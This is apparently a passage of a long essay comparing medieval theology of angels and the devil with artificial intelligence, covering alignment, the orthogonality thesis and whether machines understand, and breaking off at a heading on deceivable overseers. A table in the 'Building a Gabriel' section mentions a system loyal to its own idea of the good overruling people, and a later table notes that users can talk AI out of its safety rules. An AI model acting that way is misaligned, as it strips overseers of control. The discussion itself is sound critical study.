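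Sutherland (2022), in *Ransom theory in a new economy*, explains why this reply worked so well in Anselm's time. Gregory had pictured a slave who sells himself for money, and ancient readers accepted such sales as valid. Anselm's readers would have thought of serfs, who made up over 70 per cent of the English population in the Domesday Book survey of the 1080s. A serf belonged to his lord's estate, and the lord could reclaim him wherever he went, so a serf's choice of a new master had no effect. One serf also could not own another. Anselm was himself the lord of such an estate, as abbot and later as archbishop.

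If Sutherland is right, Anselm defeated an argument drawn from slavery with one drawn from serfdom, and many readers today would find neither institution a good guide to justice. But Anselm's conclusion can be defended without appealing to serfdom. Many people believe that nobody can sell himself into slavery, even if no one else already owns him. On their view, the devil still acquired no right over humans.

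Anselm also explains why earlier theologians had gone wrong. They saw that humans were justly punished and assumed that the devil must be acting justly in punishing them. Suppose a man hits someone who has done nothing to him. If the victim hits back, the attacker gets what he deserves, but the victim acts unjustly because he has no right to take revenge. In the same way, humans deserve what the devil does to them, but the devil has no right to do it.

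This distinction lets Anselm say that people under a tyrant may have brought it on themselves without granting that the tyrant has any right to rule them. He applies it to the "written decree" against humans that Christ cancels in Colossians 2:14, which some had read as a contract with the devil. Anselm says the decree was God's. It laid down that sinners could no longer avoid sin or its punishment by their own efforts, and it gave the devil no claim to enforce.

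Anselm's remarks about motive are less convincing. He says that the devil punished people out of malice and that "in an evil angel there can be no justice at all", which fits his belief that the devil lost his will for justice when he fell. But a judge who hates the defendant can still pass a lawful sentence. The real objection to the devil's claim is that nobody had appointed him judge. *Giving the Devil His Due*, an article on Anselm, argues that Anselm still thought God must be just towards the devil. This is compatible with denying that the devil had a right to rule humans, since a thief is owed a fair hearing even though he has no right to what he stole.

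### Abelard's jailer and Bernard's reply

The French philosopher Peter Abelard (1079–1142) agreed with Anselm and added arguments about consent. Bond, in *Another Look at Abelard's Commentary on Romans 3:26*, counts twenty-three connected questions in Abelard's commentary on Romans, roughly the first half of them about the ransom. In one, Abelard asks how the devil could have held power over Abraham, or over the beggar in Luke's Gospel whom angels carry to Abraham's side, which the wicked cannot reach.

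Abelard then argues that a servant who talks his fellow servant into deserting is the guiltier of the two, so it would be absurd for him to gain authority over the one he misled. If anything, the misled servant has a claim against him for the harm. The devil had also promised immortality, which he could not provide. At most, Abelard says, the devil is a jailer or torturer whom the lord allows to punish. When the lord forgives the prisoner, the jailer has no grounds for complaint. Jesus forgave people before he died. Ransoms are also paid to the lord who holds the captives, never to his jailer.

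Gregory mentioned the deception but still treated the sale as binding. Abelard's view is closer to how most people would judge a sale in which the buyer lied to the seller. Gregory is at least consistent, because if deceit cancels a bargain, it would also cancel the one in which the devil accepted Christ. His defenders could cite 1 Timothy 2:14, where Eve is deceived but Adam is not, to argue that Adam's consent was informed. The devil's claim to Adam's descendants is harder to defend, since they consented to nothing. Augustine could say that they inherit Adam's guilt, but then the devil's hold on them rests on guilt rather than consent.

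Bernard of Clairvaux (1090–1153), the most influential abbot of his day, replied in a long letter. According to *Note to the Following Treatise*, he wrote it on the occasion of the Council of Sens, which condemned Abelard's errors in 1140. Bernard was outraged that Abelard admitted to contradicting every teacher since the apostles. He collected verses showing that the devil holds people captive, and relied most on Jesus's words to Pilate, the Roman governor who condemned him, that Pilate would have no power over him unless it came from above. Bernard argued that power from above could not be unjust, so the devil's power over humans was just, although his will was not. The devil had seized the power wickedly and God had justly permitted it, so the justice belonged to God alone.

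Bernard was closer to his opponent Abelard than his tone implies. Abelard also thought that the devil held people by God's permission, and Anselm also thought that the permission was just. Bernard differed mainly in calling the power itself just, and his example of Pilate weakens that claim. Pilate misused the authority he had as governor to try prisoners, but the devil held no such office. Jesus's words to Pilate show that God controls even unjust power, not that God approves of the person who holds it.

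Augustine had collected similar verses in *From God Also is the Very Power to be Hurtful*. In them, kings and tyrants rule through God's wisdom, God gives Israel a king in anger, and the devil receives power over Job so that Job's goodness may appear. In the book of Job, the devil has to ask first and God tells him how far he may go, so the permission looks very like a licence.

God's permission differs from a licence, because a person does nothing wrong by using a licence, whereas the devil is guilty of the harm God allows him to do. Abelard's comparison of the devil to a jailer blurs this difference, since a jailer has orders and is not to blame for following lawful ones. Anselm is more careful when he says that the devil acted with God's permission but not at his command.

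Aquinas's position is close to Anselm's. In the third part of the *Summa Theologiae* (question 49, article 2), he says that humans deserved to be under the devil's power because they had sinned, that God justly left them under it, and that the devil used it with a wicked will to keep them from salvation. He also keeps Augustine's account, in which the devil exceeded his limits by bringing about Christ's death. But in the previous question he says that justice required a ransom only in relation to God, so Christ paid it to God and nothing to the devil. The devil's power was therefore real and even had a use, but it never gave him a right that God was obliged to respect.

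### What fallen angels keep

Losing the argument about title cost the devil none of his abilities. Aquinas holds that sin took from the fallen angels what they had received by grace and left what belonged to their nature. He works out the details in questions 64 and 109 of the first part of the *Summa*:

| What the angels had | What fallen angels have now |
|---|---|
| Natural knowledge | All of it |
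| Knowledge of God's secrets by revelation | Some, as much as God allows |
| Knowledge that leads to love of God | None |
| Rank by nature | The same rank, with power over lower demons |
| Rank by grace | None |
| Ability to inform one another | Still present |
| Ability to enlighten one another | None, because enlightening means leading a mind to God |

Aquinas says that if the demons had fully known who Christ was and what his death would do, they would never have arranged it. They understood nature far better than any human did, but their loss of revealed knowledge left them open to a disastrous mistake about what God intended.

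Aquinas thinks that demons also have an order of command, in which lower demons obey higher ones out of shared hatred of humans and of God's justice, much as criminals attach themselves to the strongest among them. The lower demons are led into worse things, and the leader is the most miserable of all, because being in charge of evil is worse than taking part in it. Among good angels, the purpose of command is to share knowledge, but demons give orders without sharing it.

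### Did fallen angels shape the natural world?

If demons keep their natural strength, they might have done more than tempt people. *Evolution, Angels, and the Origin of Evil in Aquinas, Ratzinger, and Pendergast* (Ramage 2025) examines the Jesuit physicist Richard Pendergast's argument that they did. Animals were killing one another and dying out long before there were humans, so human sin cannot have caused their suffering. Pendergast did not believe that a loving God would have designed it either, so he concluded that creatures older and more powerful than humans had disturbed God's original order. He compared their work to that of human breeders, who choose among natural variations to get the animals they want. He thought good angels steered evolution too.

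Ramage objects mainly to the scale of the proposal. Predation is only one part of a universe that fires, earthquakes and falling meteorites have shaped for nearly fourteen billion years, so the demons would have had to alter the basic laws of nature. Aquinas held that demons, like other angels, cannot bring about any transformation that nature itself could not produce. He also thought that lions had always eaten meat. Ramage adds that pain helps animals survive, and that the proposal comes close to dualism, the belief that an evil power made part of the world. He quotes the sixth-century bishop Fulgentius of Ruspe, who answered people who thought the devil had made flies. Fulgentius, following the biology of his day, reasoned that flies come from rotting plants and flesh, so the devil would have to have made plants and bodies as well.

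These objections count against any claim that demons rewrote the laws of physics, but they are weaker against the comparison with breeding. A breeder only directs natural causes, as Aquinas thought angels could, without changing any law or creating a new nature. Ramage supposes that the change to eating meat would have been sudden, with new teeth and a new gut, but the selection Pendergast describes could be slow. Pendergast's hypothesis is possible on Aquinas's principles, at least for living things, but nothing in the history of life requires it, since biologists explain predators without any breeder.

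It also leaves Pendergast with a harder question than the medieval theologians faced. They could say that God justly allowed the devil to torment humans because humans had sinned. Animals had neither sinned nor consented to anything, so God's reason for letting demons harm them cannot have been punishment.

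## The case for using angels as a model for artificial minds

Pendergast appealed to angels to explain why animals suffer. Among writers on artificial intelligence, some use angels to reassure people that a cleverer mind would not make human beings worth less, some want a model of a powerful being that serves, and some see a warning in the fallen angels. Most are mainly interested in the position of humans beside a mind that knows more and can do more.

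### Human worth beside greater minds

Andrew Davison, Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford, wrote *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine* (2023) about what Christians should think if scientists find life on other planets. In the chapter *Angels* (2023), he grants that angels differ in important ways from biological creatures, but he uses what theologians have written about them to discuss humanity's place in the universe. In a review also titled *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine*, the Dominican friar Verrill (2024) summarises Davison's argument that discovering superintelligent life would set no theological precedent, because the Judeo-Christian tradition has never doubted that such life exists. Verrill adds that humans are the lowest of God's rational creatures, with a hierarchy of angels above them.

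Most Jews and Christians before modern times believed in angels, though according to Acts 23:8 the Sadducees, a Jewish party of the first century, did not. Catholics must still believe in them, as Church Life Journal's *God and the Question of Intelligent Extraterrestrials* points out, so for them only nonhuman rational creatures with bodies would be new.

Davison uses the image of God to explain why greater minds leave human worth untouched. In passages that Thomistica's *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine* quotes, he asks why humans should be worth less because other creatures share the basis of human worth, and writes that likeness "is of its nature not a competitive matter". If two daughters both look like their mother, neither looks less like her because of the other. In an article for Christianity Today, he says of other creatures that might know and love God, "The more the merrier,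 I should think."

Davison also found that Christian theologians had written about life beyond Earth since the fifteenth century, usually in a few cheerful lines, and he concludes that it did not worry them. But such short passages are weak evidence that they were unworried, and most of these writers were imagining other inhabited worlds, not minds that would surpass their own.

In a series of essays on non-human intelligence, the Christian writer Kyle Beshears says that medieval Christians "weren't afraid of being outclassed cognitively, because they already believed they were". He thinks Christians today are more anxious because they say they believe in angels but don't expect to meet one.

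He tests this with Hebrews 13:2, which tells readers to welcome strangers because some people have entertained angels without knowing it. He asks when his readers last wondered whether a stranger in a checkout line was an angel. He also imagines a friend who wakes at 3 a.m. feeling watched and whose child hears voices. Most Western Christians, he says, would first think of sleep, stress and mental illness, as a materialist would. People who in practice count only humans as rational beings then see any other kind of rational being as a threat to their place.

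Beshears offers no evidence of how medieval people felt about ranking below angels, and older stories suggest more unease than he allows. The rabbis told of angels who despised humans and of Moses winning an argument against them, stories that would have had little appeal if nobody had minded being lower. Beshears also plans to base human uniqueness on the image of God, which he says angels lack, but Aquinas thought they had it. Davison's argument is safer because it does not need humans to be unique.

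Both men were writing about life beyond Earth, so applying their arguments to artificial intelligence extends them to a new subject. In *Love is Universal*, a review of Davison's book, DeVan (2024) proposed looking for parallels between advanced AI and extraterrestrial intelligence. Davison replied to his commentators in *Angels and AI, immortality and heresy, hierarchies and love* (2024).

Davison's own account of AI makes it harder to extend his argument about angels to AI. In Christ Church, Oxford's *AI meets theology*, he compares AI to the instruments that Aquinas discussed. A chisel in a sense produces a statue, but it is truer to say that the sculptor does, and people likewise act with AI. In *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence lecture* (Davison, 2025), he says he would have liked the name "extended intelligence", since the human is still the intelligent one in the room. If he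 is right, AI is not a greater mind than ours, and nobody needs reassuring about it. Someone who thinks he is wrong can still use his argument about angels, because it depends on what gives humans their worth rather than on what the other mind is like.

The comfort is narrower with machines, however, because a person can accept that a machine's intelligence does not lessen her worth and still lose her job to it. Medieval believers did not expect angels to take their jobs, and they believed that God had set the angels over them for their good.

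Pim Haselager's *Introduction* (2024), an article in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, includes AI in the comparison from the start. It describes how people have understood themselves by comparing themselves with machines and other beings. Freud, for example, pictured the emotions as a steam engine, while medieval thinkers preferred comparisons with animals and angels. Aquinas compared human reasoning with the angels' immediate grasp of truth, and wrote that reasoning is to understanding "as movement is to rest".

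Haselager extends the series to AI, which in his view works through the steps of an argument and reaches sound conclusions without understanding them. He thinks this lack is instructive because people have come to prize smartness above everything, and AI shows them how little it is worth without understanding, feeling and empathy. He argues that people already know war and severe inequality are bad, and that the problem is their failure to act on that knowledge.

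Some of Haselager's evidence comes from early systems. In 2020 he told a chatbot called Kuki that he had lost control over his fingers, and it suggested looking on a hand, "probably the best place to find fingers". He expected such blunders to become rarer and based his argument more on how the systems work. His point about smartness does not depend on the blunders or on machines, since the devil of the theologians understood nature better than any human and was no kinder for it.

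### Building a Gabriel

Haselager wants people to learn something about themselves from the comparison, while Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the American think tank Hudson Institute, wants engineers to use it. His *Washington Post* essay, *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, begins with alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. Many researchers fear that this task will become hopeless with a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Even a slight difference between its goals and those of humans could then be disastrous.

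Drexel observes that most of these fears are about AI pursuing its own interests, and that religious devotion is supposed to turn people away from their own interests. He therefore thinks AI companies should try to give their software "something resembling a religious experience". He suggests that a version of the Christian doctrine of original sin could make a system distrust even its own apparently good intentions, and that the Hindu idea of dharma, or rightful duty, could restrain it from seeking power. The goal would be an angel, "superior to humans in intelligence and power but sent to serve them". His example is Gabriel, who in Luke's Gospel tells Mary that she will bear Jesus.

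His evidence is mostly about human conduct. He says that religious commitment consistently does better than secular programmes at getting people to volunteer and give to charity, and at keeping them away from crime and drugs. He adds that ethicists, who study morality for a living, are no better behaved than other academics. One study even found them slightly less likely to pay their conference fees.

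His source on machines is Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence. Hwang has reported that a model scores higher on moral reasoning when it is given scripture to read. He also estimates that the leading models have already been trained on fifteen English Wikipedias' worth of Christian writing, hundreds of times the amount written about alignment.

These findings do not fit together as well as Drexel thinks. He cites ethicists, who are very good at moral reasoning, to show that such reasoning does not improve conduct. Hwang's scores measure moral reasoning, so they are weak evidence that scripture would make a model behave better. If the models have already been trained on fifteen Wikipedias' worth of Christian thought, that training has evidently not solved the problem, though Drexel could answer that most companies treat this material as background noise.

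The evidence about people is also hard to apply to models. Drexel gives no figures, and people who join a religious programme may already differ from those who do not. Even if religion does improve conduct, much of the improvement may come from belonging to a congregation that meets every week and would notice a relapse, which a model does not get from reading scripture.

Then there is the word "sent". Gabriel serves humans because God sends him, and his loyalty to God does several jobs. It tells him whom to help and how far to go, and it gives him someone to consult when people's interests conflict. Above all, obeying God is safe because God is good and makes no mistakes. An artificial system has no such master, and each of the obvious substitutes does only part of the work:

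| What the system is loyal to | What this achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever gives it orders | It remains a servant | It serves a bad master as readily as a good one |
| A written code | Its conduct does not change with its master | It meets cases that the code did not foresee |
| The good, as it understands it | It can refuse a wicked order | It may overrule people for what it takes to be their benefit |

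Aquinas saw a weakness in giving angels only general rules, since whoever decides on the exceptions takes over the lawmaker's job. A written code for a machine has the same weakness. Loyalty to the good is closest to the devotion Drexel wants, but it would also make a system hardest to command. Most people admire the three Jews who were thrown into Nebuchadnezzar's furnace for refusing to obey him, but they would want to be very sure of a machine's judgment before giving it the same resolve. Unlike Gabriel, who hears what God wants from God, a machine would have to work it out from texts that readers still interpret differently. They disagree, for example, about whether Psalm 8 mentions angels.

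Some of Drexel's materials apply to humans and not to angels. Original sin gives humans a reason to suspect their own motives, but a good angel has no original sin. The suggestion of self-suspicion may still be sound for AI, because a system that doubted its own motives would have a reason to accept correction from outside. But such a system would resemble a conscientious human more than an angel like Gabriel.

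Another difficulty is that Anselm's loyal and rebel angels began with the same two inclinations, so an engineer who copied everything God had put into the angels might get either kind. For Aquinas, the sight of God finally made the loyal angels reliable, and engineers have nothing comparable to give an artificial mind. Drexel's angel is a good description of what people should want, a being whose greater power gives it no claim to be master, but it is much less help with how to build one.

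### Whether intelligence brings goodness

Other writers are more interested in the fallen angels than in Gabriel. In an opinion piece on Anglican Ink, Jagannathan says he thinks people can learn from the demons how vulnerable their minds are to manipulation, including the pressure that AI and related technologies put on intellectual life. He has little patience with talk of an evil superintelligence.

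Redding, a founder of the Christian Transhumanist Association, takes on the possibility of a hostile superior mind directly. Redding (2024), in *Playing God*, a recorded talk, discusses the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If it is true, a brilliant machine could devote itself to turning the universe into paperclips, and making it more intelligent would not make it want anything better. (Haselager borrows the word for a different claim, that smartness can grow without sentience.)

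Redding argues that classical Christianity, especially in its Catholic and Orthodox forms, rejects the thesis. In its doctrine, the three persons of the Trinity share every action, so the highest intelligence has no conflicting aims. He quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who says that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it. At the end of the *Divine Comedy*, Dante sees God and finds his desire and will turning with the love that moves the stars. Redding concludes that "intelligence itself is alignment".

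He admits that Satan is a problem for this, since on his view such a creature should not have been possible. He answers that Satan is more like a virus or a parasite, and "is not a superintelligence at all." He cites the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a sub-personal force, and the French thinker René Girard, who held that Satan has no real being and lives as a parasite on humans. He also points to Dante's Satan, a monster at the bottom of hell who chews on the damned and whose beating wings freeze the ice that traps him.

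Redding regards this as something like a consensus, but Augustine, Anselm, Aquinas and Scotus did not hold this view. Aquinas thought the devil was probably the highest of all the angels and kept his natural knowledge after he fell. Dante's monster shows what Satan became after he rebelled, not the mind that rebelled. If Satan was a parasite from the beginning, there was no angel to fall, and the origin of evil again needs explaining.

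Redding could make a stronger case by dropping the parasite. If even the devil wanted something good in the wrong way, as Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas held, then no mind could want paperclips for no reason at all. Aquinas's loyal angels cannot turn away from God once they see him, so at the highest level knowledge and goodness do go together. And since Aquinas traced the first sin to a failure of attention, a defender of Redding can say that the devil, though brilliant, did not fully apply his intelligence to the one question that mattered.

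People who want to use the fall as a warning can accept nearly all of this. Hart's sentence is about knowing the good, and a mind can be excellent at solving problems without that knowledge. For Aquinas, intelligence alone never brings a creature to the sight of God, so a stronger intellect would not supply what is missing. Anselm imagined an angel that wanted only its own happiness. A machine like that would aim higher as it became more intelligent, and it would be dangerous even though happiness is a good thing to want.

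Classical Christianity therefore rejects the broad form of the orthogonality thesis, because it denies that a mind could have just any goal. But it accepts that a mind can be far more capable than a human one and still want something that ruins the humans in its way, which is the part of the thesis that worries AI researchers.

Redding draws his advice for building AI from biology. In *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins argues that an animal's genes cooperate because they all reach the next generation through the same offspring. A parasite's genes travel from host to host instead, so they gain nothing from the host's long-term success. Dawkins extended the principle to ideas, which also copy themselves from mind to mind. The physicist David Deutsch later argued that an idea can spread only because people have thought about it and found it useful or true, or because it stops them from thinking.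 Redding says that ideas of each kind form alliances over time.

He concludes that engineers should bring an AI system into relationships of reason, communication and trust, in which better ideas do well. He argues against trying to give the system fixed goals, because a few generations of change would remove them.

This is partly sensible, since a system that can examine its ideas with others has some chance of noticing a bad one. But it assumes that whoever copies and alters AI systems will favour the ones that reason honestly, and companies have reasons to select for other things, such as sales. The angels are also poor evidence that good relationships are enough to keep a mind good. The devil lived among loyal angels, and God offered him everything he needed to stay good. In Jubilees, the Watchers went wrong after keeping company with humans.

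### Iblis reviews the human race

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander turned the comparison round and put humans in the place of AI. His title, Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, is the question from Psalm 8 that the angels in the Talmud ask as a complaint. It is a comic dialogue, set on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, a real interviewer, with God and Iblis as the guests. God is proud of his humans and has just been praising the mathematician Terence Tao. Iblis, who in the Qur'an will not bow to a creature made of clay, now has test results to support him:

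| What Iblis says about humans | What people say about AI |
|---|---|
| They solve a problem they met at school and fail a new one that needs the same mathematics | It repeats patterns from its training |
| Someone with a doctorate cannot draw a good map of Europe from memory | It does not have the expert knowledge its makers advertise |
| They will do harmful things if an authority figure tells them to | Users can talk it out of its safety rules |
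| Bigger chimpanzee brains have hit a wall | Bigger models have hit a wall |
| Each one needs eight glasses of water a day | It uses too much water |

Patel asks why people who know so many facts rarely combine them. Most English speakers have never noticed the rule that makes "a beautiful little antique blue Italian hunting cap" sound right, and some never realise that the alphabet song and "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" have the same tune. God replies that no mind works out everything that follows from what it knows. He says he once forgot whether P equals NP, a famous problem in computer science, and took fifteen or perhaps thirty seconds to work it out again.

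Most of what Iblis reports about humans is true, but readers know that his conclusion is false, because they are human and they think. So a list of mistakes, even very strange ones, cannot by itself prove that a mind understands nothing. Haselager says that no human would make the error his chatbot made, but Iblis has found human errors that presumably no angel would make. The joke does not prove that AI understands, because readers cannot observe an AI system from the inside as they can themselves. Alexander also mocks AI's defenders through his God, who blames one failure on an obsolete version, trusts in lines on graphs, and has a book to sell.

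God admits that humans fail the tests but does not give up on them. He says something about them reminds him of himself, even when they make mistakes. He thinks of them as his children, who do ridiculous things, and he wants to see them through to the end. Iblis has seen the same results and wants to start over. A superior artificial mind could know everything Iblis knows about people and agree with either God or Iblis.

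## Why artificial minds may not be like angels

Some critics of the comparison with angels doubt that a machine could side with God, Iblis or anyone else, because they doubt that it has a mind. Even if machines come to have minds, they will differ from angels in having human makers, who are much easier to deceive than God. The failures that one leading AI company described in 2026 also look little like the pride that theologians found in the devil.

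### Computer parts and angelic ideas

The American philosopher Howard Kainz wrote a master's thesis on Aquinas's angels in the 1960s, as he recalls in *Certain Angelic Characteristics of Computers*, a magazine article. When he later became familiar with computers, he noticed that their parts resembled powers that Aquinas gave to angels. He set out eleven parallels in *Artificial Intelligence and Angelology*, a paper for the Twentieth World Congress of Philosophy. Angels interested him because they would have consciousness in a pure state, so a philosopher can study it without first deciding whether human consciousness is anything more than the brain at work. These are some of his parallels:

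| In a computer | In an angel, according to Kainz |
|---|---|
| A processor with no moving parts | No material part, so the angel knows itself directly and completely |
| Read-only memory | Knowledge that the angel has had since its creation |
| Working memory | A lower angel's capacity to receive knowledge |
| A hard drive | An intellectual memory that holds images of all things |
| New software that does everything the old version did | The fewer and broader ideas of the higher angels |
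| A network | The passing of light from higher angels to lower ones |

Most of these parallels concern storing and moving information, which is much less than understanding it. A hard drive can hold ten thousand photographs of horses although nothing in it knows what a horse is. The parallel with working memory is reversed, since more of it makes a better computer, but the angels with the most room to receive knowledge are the lowest, because they start with the least. Kainz (2011) admitted in a later version that some of the connections stretch the analogy. A version on Catholic Exchange mentions Windows 7 where the congress paper had Windows NT, but the rest of that parallel is almost the same, so the parallel evidently did not depend on what computers could do.

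Kainz himself saw a large gap between angels and computers, because an angel knows things at once while a computer works through a sequence of operations. He suggested that the gap would be narrower if Scotus was right that angels contain a kind of matter and reason in steps.

Chua (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, replied to the congress paper by defending Aquinas on this point. Aquinas thought that a mind understands a thing by receiving its form without its matter, so a mind made partly of matter could not always be understanding, as an angel's mind is. The obstacle cannot be bodily matter alone, because matter is bodily by having a bodily form, and minds can grasp bodily forms once they have separated them from matter. Matter of any kind must therefore be an obstacle, so angels can have none.

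Chua quotes the French Dominican Reginald Garrigou-Lagrange, who denies in *Angelic Nature And Knowledge* that angels reason in steps. A better, faster computer is still "ultimately sequential, and hence less excellent." Chua argues that people who want to think more like angels should seek the gifts of the Holy Spirit.

This is a good argument that computers are not like angels, but it does not show that they rank below humans. Aquinas thought humans also reason in steps, except for a few first principles they grasp at once, such as that a thing cannot both be and not be. A machine could surpass people just by being much better at reasoning in steps.

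### Whether a machine understands

Jagannathan's objection, in an essay in Public Discourse (2024), would apply to a machine of any speed. He told his students that he was sceptical about AI but worried that his scepticism was mere prejudice in favour of creatures like us. Aquinas's theory of mind helped him because it covers angels, which have no brains or senses. Someone who accepts that angels think cannot be denying that machines have minds just because machines lack human bodies.

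On this theory, to understand something is to grasp its nature. People can think about a particular horse, such as Alexander the Great's Bucephalus, but what they understand is what it is to be a horse. Jagannathan says that a mind that understands this way is free from material limits in two ways. Its intellect can grasp anything intelligible and does not merely take impressions from its surroundings, as wax does. Its will sets its own goals and orders them.

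He finds neither freedom in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. They recombine what people have written without trying to understand the world, so he compares their output to an echo in a cave, which is not the rocks speaking. They also have no purposes of their own. He says people tend to think otherwise because they mistake the intelligence needed to use a tool for intelligence in the tool, especially when its workings are hidden.

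Jagannathan does notice one likeness between language models and angels. Aquinas held that angels who visit people do not really speak, because speech needs a body. They imitate the sounds of speech to convey to humans what angels themselves know without words. A language model also produces the appearance of human speech. But Gabriel understands his message to Mary, whereas Jagannathan holds that the only thought behind a model's words is that of the people who wrote the texts it learned from.

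Part of the essay is about AI's performance, and that part is now out of date. Jagannathan describes a chatbot that gives a complete answer after a moment, and sees "nothing truly discursive in what it does", meaning that it does not reason from one thought to the next. AI systems now write out long chains of reasoning and act on them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, examined runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours. The comparison to an echo is also now a poor one, since an echo only returns what someone shouted, and AI systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before.

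The claims about understanding and will are harder to test. A system might in principle produce everything a mathematician would write and understand none of it, so no performance can refute Jagannathan outright. But people, too, can judge one another's minds only from words and conduct, much as Aquinas's angels infer a thought from a pulse. If performance is no evidence of understanding or will in machines, something else must justify treating it as evidence in people. The usual answer is that other people are the same kind of creature as oneself, which is reasonable but close to the prejudice Jagannathan wanted to avoid.

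Language makes this problem especially acute for followers of Aquinas. Lazzari (2024), in *AI/ML Chatbots' Souls, or Transformers*, notes that philosophers today put Aquinas's arguments for an immaterial human soul in distinctively linguistic terms. He therefore asks whether a chatbot's construction and use of language justify saying that it has such a soul too. His subtitle, *Less Than Meets the Eye*, strongly suggests that his answer is no. If fluent language were enough to prove an immaterial soul, chatbots would have one, so anyone who denies that they do needs a further premise in the argument about humans.

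Jagannathan says that minds set their own goals instead of simply being given them, but Anselm's angel also had to receive its first inclinations from its maker. So being given goals by engineers does not show that a system has no will. It would matter more whether the system could recognise its goals as goals and weigh one against another, and there is no agreed test for that.

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which two Vatican offices issued with Pope Francis's approval, takes a similar position. It distinguishes reason, which moves from step to step, from intellect, the direct grasp of truth on which reasoning depends. It holds that AI can perform tasks but not think, and adds in a footnote that even a future system that seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature." Neither the successes nor the failures of machines can test this claim, but evidence could count against some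 of the document's other claims. It describes AI as mostly a collection of narrow systems for tasks such as translation or storm prediction, which is out of date. It also says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which allows that it might in the future.

### A proof that nobody had read

In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, with the velocity becoming infinite. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It is 166 pages long, with a version in 616,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When Gamburd wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said that they had read the whole proof.

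Gamburd, a mathematician, argues that for three centuries the people who proved deep theorems also understood why they were true. A computer's certificate shows that every step of a proof is valid, but it does not give the reasoning behind it. He does not object to using computers in mathematics, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. A computer checked nearly two thousand cases, but humans had devised the strategy and could explain it. He expects AI systems to produce proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime, because their training rewards any proof that passes the checker, whether or not a person can read it.

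An artificial mind that produces an unreadable proof performs brilliantly, but its performance is very unlike the knowledge of angels, who see the reasons for a conclusion along with the conclusion itself. Higher angels can also, as Kainz notes, put what they know into terms that lower ones understand, whereas people who accept an unreadable proof learn that something is true without learning why.

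Much of this difference depends on how people use the systems. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, worked on the same problem with machine assistance, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd also describes a test by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, who would give a system no outside data or theory and ask it whether a famous conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. Sarnak expects it to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that people developed to understand the subject. Passing would still only be a performance, but it would be much harder to explain without supposing that the system understood the subject.

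### Makers who are less than what they make

God made the angels and is greater than they are. If an artificial mind surpasses its human makers, lesser creatures will have made a greater one, which raises the question of why it should obey them.

The Vatican uses an old argument against idols from the Book of Wisdom, a Jewish work in Catholic Bibles, which holds that the maker of an idol "is better than the objects he worships" because he is alive and they never have been. The argument does not depend on how skilful the object is, so it applies even to a machine that is cleverer than its makers, as long as the machine is lifeless. If people ever made something with a mind, the argument would not apply, so this objection depends on the earlier one about understanding.

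If AI is a tool, its origin gives people a stronger claim over it than they ever had over angels. In Aquinas's account, angels do not exist for human use, whereas people build AI systems for that purpose, supply the writing they learn from and keep them running. "Obedience" would then hardly be the right word, since tools do not obey their users.

If an AI system did have a mind, having made it would give its makers a weaker claim over it. Children owe their parents a good deal, but parents do not own them, and parental authority fades as children grow up. By Aquinas's standard for governing free people, engineers who made a mind purely for their own use would be treating it as a slave.

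Angels also have a reason to obey God besides his having made them. He knows better than they do what is good for them, so they can obey without being misled. Human makers cannot promise this. People who demanded obedience from a greater mind merely because they existed first would be repeating Satan's mistake in the *Life of Adam and Eve*. Having made the mind is a better reason to demand obedience, but it gives the maker duties as well as rights. Benanti holds developers, companies and governments responsible for AI, and says that they must not use the complexity of what they have built as an excuse.

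### AI as a master

Catholic writers reject the idea of AI as humanity's master, though they are mostly not imagining a machine that seizes power. Benanti fears that people will inadvertently set up "a new, lifeless authority" by leaving critical decisions to machines. He would allow work on superintelligence only with clear public consent and broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and control it.

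He also insists that AI systems must never have rights, because rights belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection. By this standard, infants would have none. His case for human control does not depend on this claim, which could do lasting harm if he is wrong about whether machines can have minds.

The Vatican warns that treating AI as a master is a kind of idolatry. In its view, people who turn to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves are worshipping something human, so that humanity "becomes enslaved to its own work". AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because it appears to speak. Haselager raises a related concern in *From Angels to Artificial Agents* about programs that produce convincing statements on religious topics without understanding them.

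The Vatican accepts that people may become less able to control AI as systems learn more independently, and that researchers' warnings that AI could threaten human survival deserve serious attention. But it considers malicious people the more pressing danger.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, among the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching. He signed the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the rights of workers, and the Vatican published it ten days later. He warned of autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively" (JURIST, *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*). That August, he also said that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).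 The warning about weapons concerns machines that nobody controls, whereas economic colonialism would involve people using AI to dominate other people.

All these warnings apply even if AI has no mind. People who let a machine make all their decisions are ruled by it in practice, though it may understand nothing, but they have not given it a right to rule. In the Vatican's view, people who follow an AI system's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it.

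### Overseers who can be deceived

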